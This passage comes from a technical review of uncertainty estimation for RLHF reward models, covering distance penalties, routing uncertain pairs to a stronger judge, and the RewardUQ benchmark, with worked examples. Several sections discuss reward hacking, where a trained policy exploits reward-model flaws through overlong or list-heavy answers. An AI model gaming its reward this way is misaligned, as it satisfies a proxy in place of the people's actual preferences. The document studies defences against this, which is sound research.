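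*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of numbers and learns to discard information unrelated to preference. During policy training, the method subtracts a penalty based on how far these numbers are from those of the starting policy's responses. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread and correlation of the numbers. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much further from the starting policy's responses than the trained policies' other responses were. This pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets, but it did not appear in an ordinary reward model.

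In one helpfulness test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 preferred the full method's results to those from an ensemble's mean in 50.9% of comparisons and preferred the ensemble's in 13.6%. Most of this advantage came from the new reward model. Without the distance penalty, the method still won 49.2% of comparisons with the ensemble and lost 15.3%. Against the version without the penalty, the full method won 28.2% of comparisons and lost 24.2%, with the rest tied. The penalty helped more on the harmlessness task, where the full method won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

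Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that an ordinary reward model can still provide a useful signal of distance. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward. They trained it on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows best-of-n accuracy, with the first column using whichever n worked best.

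| Benchmark | Reward, best n | Reward, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from sampling too many responses. It worked much less well when the small network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's. A predictor that was too accurate also did slightly worse, because it could reproduce the features of even unusual responses.

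However, choosing the most typical response without using the reward beat the reward model on all three benchmarks. The gain may therefore come largely from avoiding badly formatted answers. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Accuracy was 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions offer only a few options, which also suggests that many of the chosen responses had no answer a program could grade.

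Both methods measure distance from the starting policy's responses, not from the responses people compared. They will therefore penalize an excellent answer if the starting policy would rarely have written anything like it. They could also miss some of the mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A summary twice the usual length is probably far from the training data, but a list is not, since 8% of the training responses were lists. The policy used lists in half of its responses, and a developer can detect that increase only by looking at many responses together.

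### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can also use distance to decide when to consult a more reliable judge. Xu and colleagues added SNGP to their pairwise model, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 human comparisons. The model divides each margin by

u = √(1 + λv),

where v is the variance that grows with distance from the training pairs and λ sets its weight. In effect, u is a separate temperature for each pair. With u = 1.3, a margin of 2 becomes 1.54, and the preference probability falls from 0.88 to 0.82. Unlike a single temperature, this can change which pairs the model is most confident about.

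Pairs with u above a threshold went to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers. The table compares this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
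| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 86% of the improvement from sending all of them, compared with 36% for random pairs. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the number of calls understates the computation they used. For the same computing time, choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random.

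These results are good evidence that u helps find mistakes, but they don't show that distance is the reason. The experiment didn't compare u with sending the judge the pairs with the smallest margins, which wouldn't require SNGP. On RM-Bench, most of the advantage over random choice came from mathematics and code, where the judge was far better than the preference model. A rule that sent all pairs in those subjects to the judge might also do well.

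Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 29.8% when about 18% of pairs went to the judge. It was 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen pairs went to the judge and 28.1% without the judge. The differences are small, and language models graded the responses.

The system also trains on a preference probability close to 1 whenever the judge picks a winner, and on 0.5 only when the judge calls a tie. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, the judge's verdict can therefore replace a reasonable probability with an overconfident one. If the judge is as biased toward unnecessary lists as the reward model, sending it the pair will not correct the mistake.

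## Four ways of estimating uncertainty compared on the same data

Most of the studies so far used their own uncertainty method, training data and test, so their results don't show which method works best. *RewardUQ*, the ETH Zurich comparison from February 2026, trained four common methods on the same preference data and tested them on the same benchmark. Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, and bounds the score between r − k·u and r + k·u, where the developer chooses k.

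### How each method gets its uncertainty

All four methods start from a pretrained language model, which converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding.

The first method, which Melikidze and colleagues also used, freezes the language model and trains 20 small networks, called heads, that each turn z into a score. The mean of the 20 scores is r and their standard deviation is u. The heads start from different random parameters, and training makes their scores more similar on text like the training data. On other text they should keep more of their initial differences. To encourage this, the training loss penalizes a head for moving away from its starting parameters. A second penalty keeps the scores centred near zero, as in the Google ensembles. The best settings the team found left out the first penalty for two of the ten starting models and the second for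 three.

This ensemble takes little compute. If z has 1,024 numbers, the 20 heads have about 3 million parameters in total, and the language model has to process each response only once. Pan and colleagues object that ensembles take too much compute for large language models, but their objection applies mainly to ensembles of complete models.

In the second method, each ensemble member changes how the language model processes the text. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each one, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has about 131,000 parameters at the team's setting, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million. The ensemble has eight sets of corrections, called adapters, each with its own final layer. The mean and standard deviation of the eight scores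 again give r and u, but the language model must process every response eight times.

The third method trains a single policy with DPO and uses its implicit reward, which is a coefficient times log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Dropout sets a random 1% to 10% of the numbers in the embedding to zero just before the layer that predicts the next word. It is normally switched off after training, but this method leaves it on and scores each response with 20 random patterns of zeros. Each pattern gives the response a slightly different probability and therefore a slightly different reward. If the coefficient is 0.01 and log(π/π_ref) is 90, 100 and 110 for three of the patterns, their rewards are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 (leaving out the constant), with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

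The fourth method, the Bayesian linear head, freezes the language model and trains one layer of weights θ, so that r = θᵀz. Instead of training several versions, it calculates how much the weights could change without fitting the data much worse. It assumes beforehand that the weights are normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. After training, it approximates their distribution by another normal one, centred on the trained weights. The uncertainty of a response's score is then

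u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the training pairs. With only one feature, H is the sum of the squared differences plus λ. If the responses differ by 1 in 100 training pairs and λ is tiny, H is about 100, and a response with z = 2 has an uncertainty of 2/√100 = 0.2. With only four such pairs, the uncertainty is about 1. The method is therefore least certain about features that few comparisons have tested.

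The full formula multiplies each pair's term by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Following earlier work, the ETH team left this factor out because it changes whenever the weights do, so H would have to be recalculated from scratch each time. Leaving it out makes u at most half of what the full formula would give for features that the data cover well.

A worse problem is that H is built only from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a second feature records the topic, which is the same for both responses. The comparisons give no information about this feature, so its entry in H is just λ. If λ is 0.01 and the topic feature equals 1, the response's uncertainty rises from 0.2 to about 10, even though the topic, like the free constant, cancels out of every margin. Applying the formula to the difference between the two responses' embeddings would avoid the problem. The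 Bayesian head did well in the experiments, so the effect was probably much milder there.

### From score limits to probability bounds

*RewardUQ* turns the limits on two scores into bounds on a preference probability, as Melikidze and colleagues do, by taking the smallest and largest plausible margins. Suppose response A scores 1.2 ± 0.4 and response B scores 0.5 ± 0.2. The margin is 0.7, so the preference probability is 0.67. The smallest plausible margin is A's lower limit minus B's upper limit, 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the largest is A's upper limit minus B's lower limit, 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. The bounds on the probability are therefore 0.52 and 0.79.

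These bounds allow for both errors being at their largest at once. If the errors were independent, their sizes would combine as √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45, and the bounds would be 0.56 and 0.76. In an ensemble, the right width depends on which members give the high scores. The table shows two ensembles of three heads, with k = 2, that both give A and B exactly the scores and limits above.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean ± 2 standard deviations |
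|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both ensembles | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.4 |
| B, first ensemble | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Margin, first ensemble | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| B, second ensemble | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Margin, second ensemble | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |

In the first ensemble, the heads that score A higher than the other heads do also score B higher, so most of their disagreement cancels out of the margin and the bounds should be 0.62 and 0.71. Bounds of 0.52 and 0.79 are right only for the second ensemble. A developer can get the right width for either ensemble by taking the standard deviation of the heads' margins instead of combining the limits on each score. The open-source *RewardUQ* package returns only a score and two limits for each response, so its users would have to change the code to do this.

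### Confidence, correctness and the ranking score

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. In the example, A's range is 0.8 to 1.6 and B's is 0.3 to 0.7, so the prediction that A is better is confident. Equivalently, the lower bound on A's preference probability is above 0.5.

Confidence in this sense depends on whether both bounds are on the same side of 0.5, not on how high the preference probability is. A prediction with bounds of 0.52 and 0.54 is confident, even though the preferred response has only a slight advantage, while a prediction of 0.95 with bounds of 0.40 and 0.998 is not, because either response could be the preferred one.

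A prediction can be confident or not and right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. An ideal model has many confident right predictions and few confident wrong ones. To rank models with one number, the ETH team uses

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where T and F count the right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF count the confident ones among them. With α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so accuracy doesn't matter. With α = 1, it is the number of confident right predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the total. The team used α = 0.2 as a compromise.

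The next table shows the score for four invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs. Two of the models have limits of zero width, so all their predictions count as confident, as with an ordinary reward model that has no uncertainty estimate.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful limits | 480 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
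| 80% accurate, zero width | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% accurate, never confident | 0 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% accurate, zero width | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, the model with useful limits scores only slightly higher than the equally accurate model without them, and clearly lower than the 90% accurate model, which gives no warning of its errors. Better accuracy alone can therefore raise the ranking score, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that one method estimates uncertainty better than another.

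The score also depends on k. If k were 3 instead of 2 in the earlier example, the limits would be 0.6 to 1.8 for A and 0.2 to 0.8 for B, so they would overlap and the prediction would no longer be confident. The team used k = 2 for the heads and for dropout, but k = 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so part of any difference between the methods may come from this choice. Comparing the methods at the same share of confident predictions would remove this effect.

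### Calibration of the bounds

A calibrated upper bound should be at least as high as the observed frequency. To test this, *RewardUQ* sorts the upper bounds into bins and adds up the amounts by which the frequencies exceed them:

EBCE = Σ (n_b / n) × max(frequency_b − upper bound_b, 0).

EBCE stands for expected bound calibration error. If the average upper bound in a bin is 0.79 and people prefer the response 75% of the time, the bin adds nothing to the error. If they prefer it 85% of the time, the excess is 0.06. Lower bounds need no separate test, because each pair counts in both orders and the lower bound for A against B is one minus the upper bound for B against A.

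A model can get an EBCE of zero by always giving bounds of 0 and 1, but its ranking score would then also be zero. Narrow bounds can also get a low EBCE. If the bounds have zero width, each bin in which the frequency is too high has a mirror image in which it is too low by the same amount, and the EBCE counts only the first kind. It is therefore exactly half the ordinary ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.06 would have an EBCE of 0.03 without estimating any uncertainty, so a low EBCE is weak evidence that the bounds carry information.

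### The experiments

The team trained the models on three sets of preference pairs: about 62,000 from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from Skywork and 273,000 from the data used to train the language model Tulu 3. They started from two families of language models. The Qwen 3 models are general-purpose and have 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen 3 models that had already been further trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

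| Method | Trained parts of the language model | Scores per response | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | None | 20 | 32 billion |
| LoRA adapters | Small corrections | 8 | 4 billion |
| Dropout on implicit reward | All layers | 20 | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | None | 1, plus a formula | 32 billion |

The team used about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and starting model. Among the settings that gave an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, they chose those with the highest ranking score. They used the same settings for the other two training sets, where different ones might have worked better. They then tested the models on RewardBench and averaged the results across its chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning categories.

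The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* presents the scores in charts without a table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

### The starting model

The choice of starting model had a large effect, especially on the two methods that freeze the language model. The small heads and the Bayesian head did worse than the adapters and dropout when built on general-purpose Qwen 3 models, but improved greatly when built on Skywork reward models. This makes sense because a head can use only what is already in the embedding, and a model trained to predict text may not represent the qualities that people compare. The adapters and dropout can change the representation during training, so they depend less on the starting model.

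The team concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better by starting from a reward model. This is probably good advice for accuracy, since the Skywork models raised overall accuracy and the share of confident right predictions. It is less clear that they improved the uncertainty estimates. They had already been trained on roughly 100 to 400 times as many preference pairs as the new training sets contain, and higher accuracy raises the ranking score even when the limits are uninformative. Reporting the score at α = 0 for both model families would help separate the effect of accuracy from that of better uncertainty estimates.

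A shared starting model can also give all 20 heads the same errors, as it did in the Google ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Here the starting model was trained on preferences as well as language, so the heads may share even more errors. Comparing heads on several separately trained reward models would test this, but *RewardUQ* doesn't include that comparison.

### Larger models and overconfidence

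Ranking scores improved less and less as the models grew. The team attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models, which the score penalizes. As evidence, they report that confident wrong predictions decreased more slowly than confident correct ones increased.

That pattern would appear even if the models became no more overconfident. The first model in the ranking table is confident on 60% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. If a larger model had the same two shares but was right on 85% of pairs instead of 80%, its confident right predictions would rise from 480 to 510 per 1,000 pairs, while its confident wrong ones would fall only from 40 to 30. Accuracy also sometimes levelled off with size, which could slow the improvement by itself.

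The calibration diagrams don't clearly support the explanation either. They cover two Qwen 3 models trained on UltraFeedback, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model's probabilities were mostly near 0.5, and its more extreme predictions were slightly overconfident. The larger model could still be overconfident in the sense that its score limits are too narrow, since the probabilities and the limits measure different things. A direct test would compare the share of wrong predictions that are confident at each size. Above 4 billion parameters, any conclusion about size is based only on the two methods that freeze the language model.

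All four methods had an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.01 in these diagrams. The *RewardUQ* project page states that ECE stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 in every configuration, but the paper's appendix describes those levels only as typical. It reports a sharp spike in EBCE for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and suggests that overfitting may be the cause.

An ECE just below 0.10 is not especially good, since even the overconfident model in the worked example at the start had an ECE of 0.064. The comparison also doesn't report a Brier score or log loss, which would show whether a low ECE comes only from cautious predictions.

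### One label per pair

RewardBench records one winner for each pair, so the test can't check whether a particular pair's bounds contain the share of people who prefer the response. Opposite errors can cancel within a bin, as they can with single predictions. Bounds of 0.52 and 0.79 would pass even if the true share were 0.40 for half the pairs in the bin and 0.94 for the other half.

The labels also differ from ordinary human votes. Most RewardBench pairs have a clear winner by design, and UltraFeedback's training labels come from a language model. The ECE here therefore measures how well confidence matches accuracy on the benchmark. How well confidence matches human agreement rates could be quite different.

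*RewardUQ* also lacks a simple baseline for the uncertainty estimates. It mentions earlier work that uses the margin as a measure of confidence but leaves the margin out of the comparison, so the results don't show that any of the four methods finds errors better than the margin alone.

### Responses from an optimized policy

The ETH team left out policy training because its many settings make it hard to tell whether a better policy comes from better uncertainty estimates. That is a reasonable way to study the estimates, but the methods that do best on RewardBench may not be the most reliable when a policy is trained against them. RewardBench's responses were not written to raise these models' scores, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

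The Bayesian linear head's uncertainty grows as an embedding moves away from zero, but this doesn't necessarily protect against extreme responses. The score is linear too, so along any one direction the score and the uncertainty grow in proportion. Suppose one number in the embedding records how many words a response has above the average, and the head adds 0.02 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A response with 50 extra words gains 1.0 points with an uncertainty of 0.05, and one with 200 extra words gains 4.0 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With k = 0.5, the lower limit rises from about 0.98 to 3.90. A policy trained on the lower limit would therefore keep making its responses longer, because the head's weight on length is positive with little uncertainty, and a linear formula can't represent a preference for length that stops at some point.
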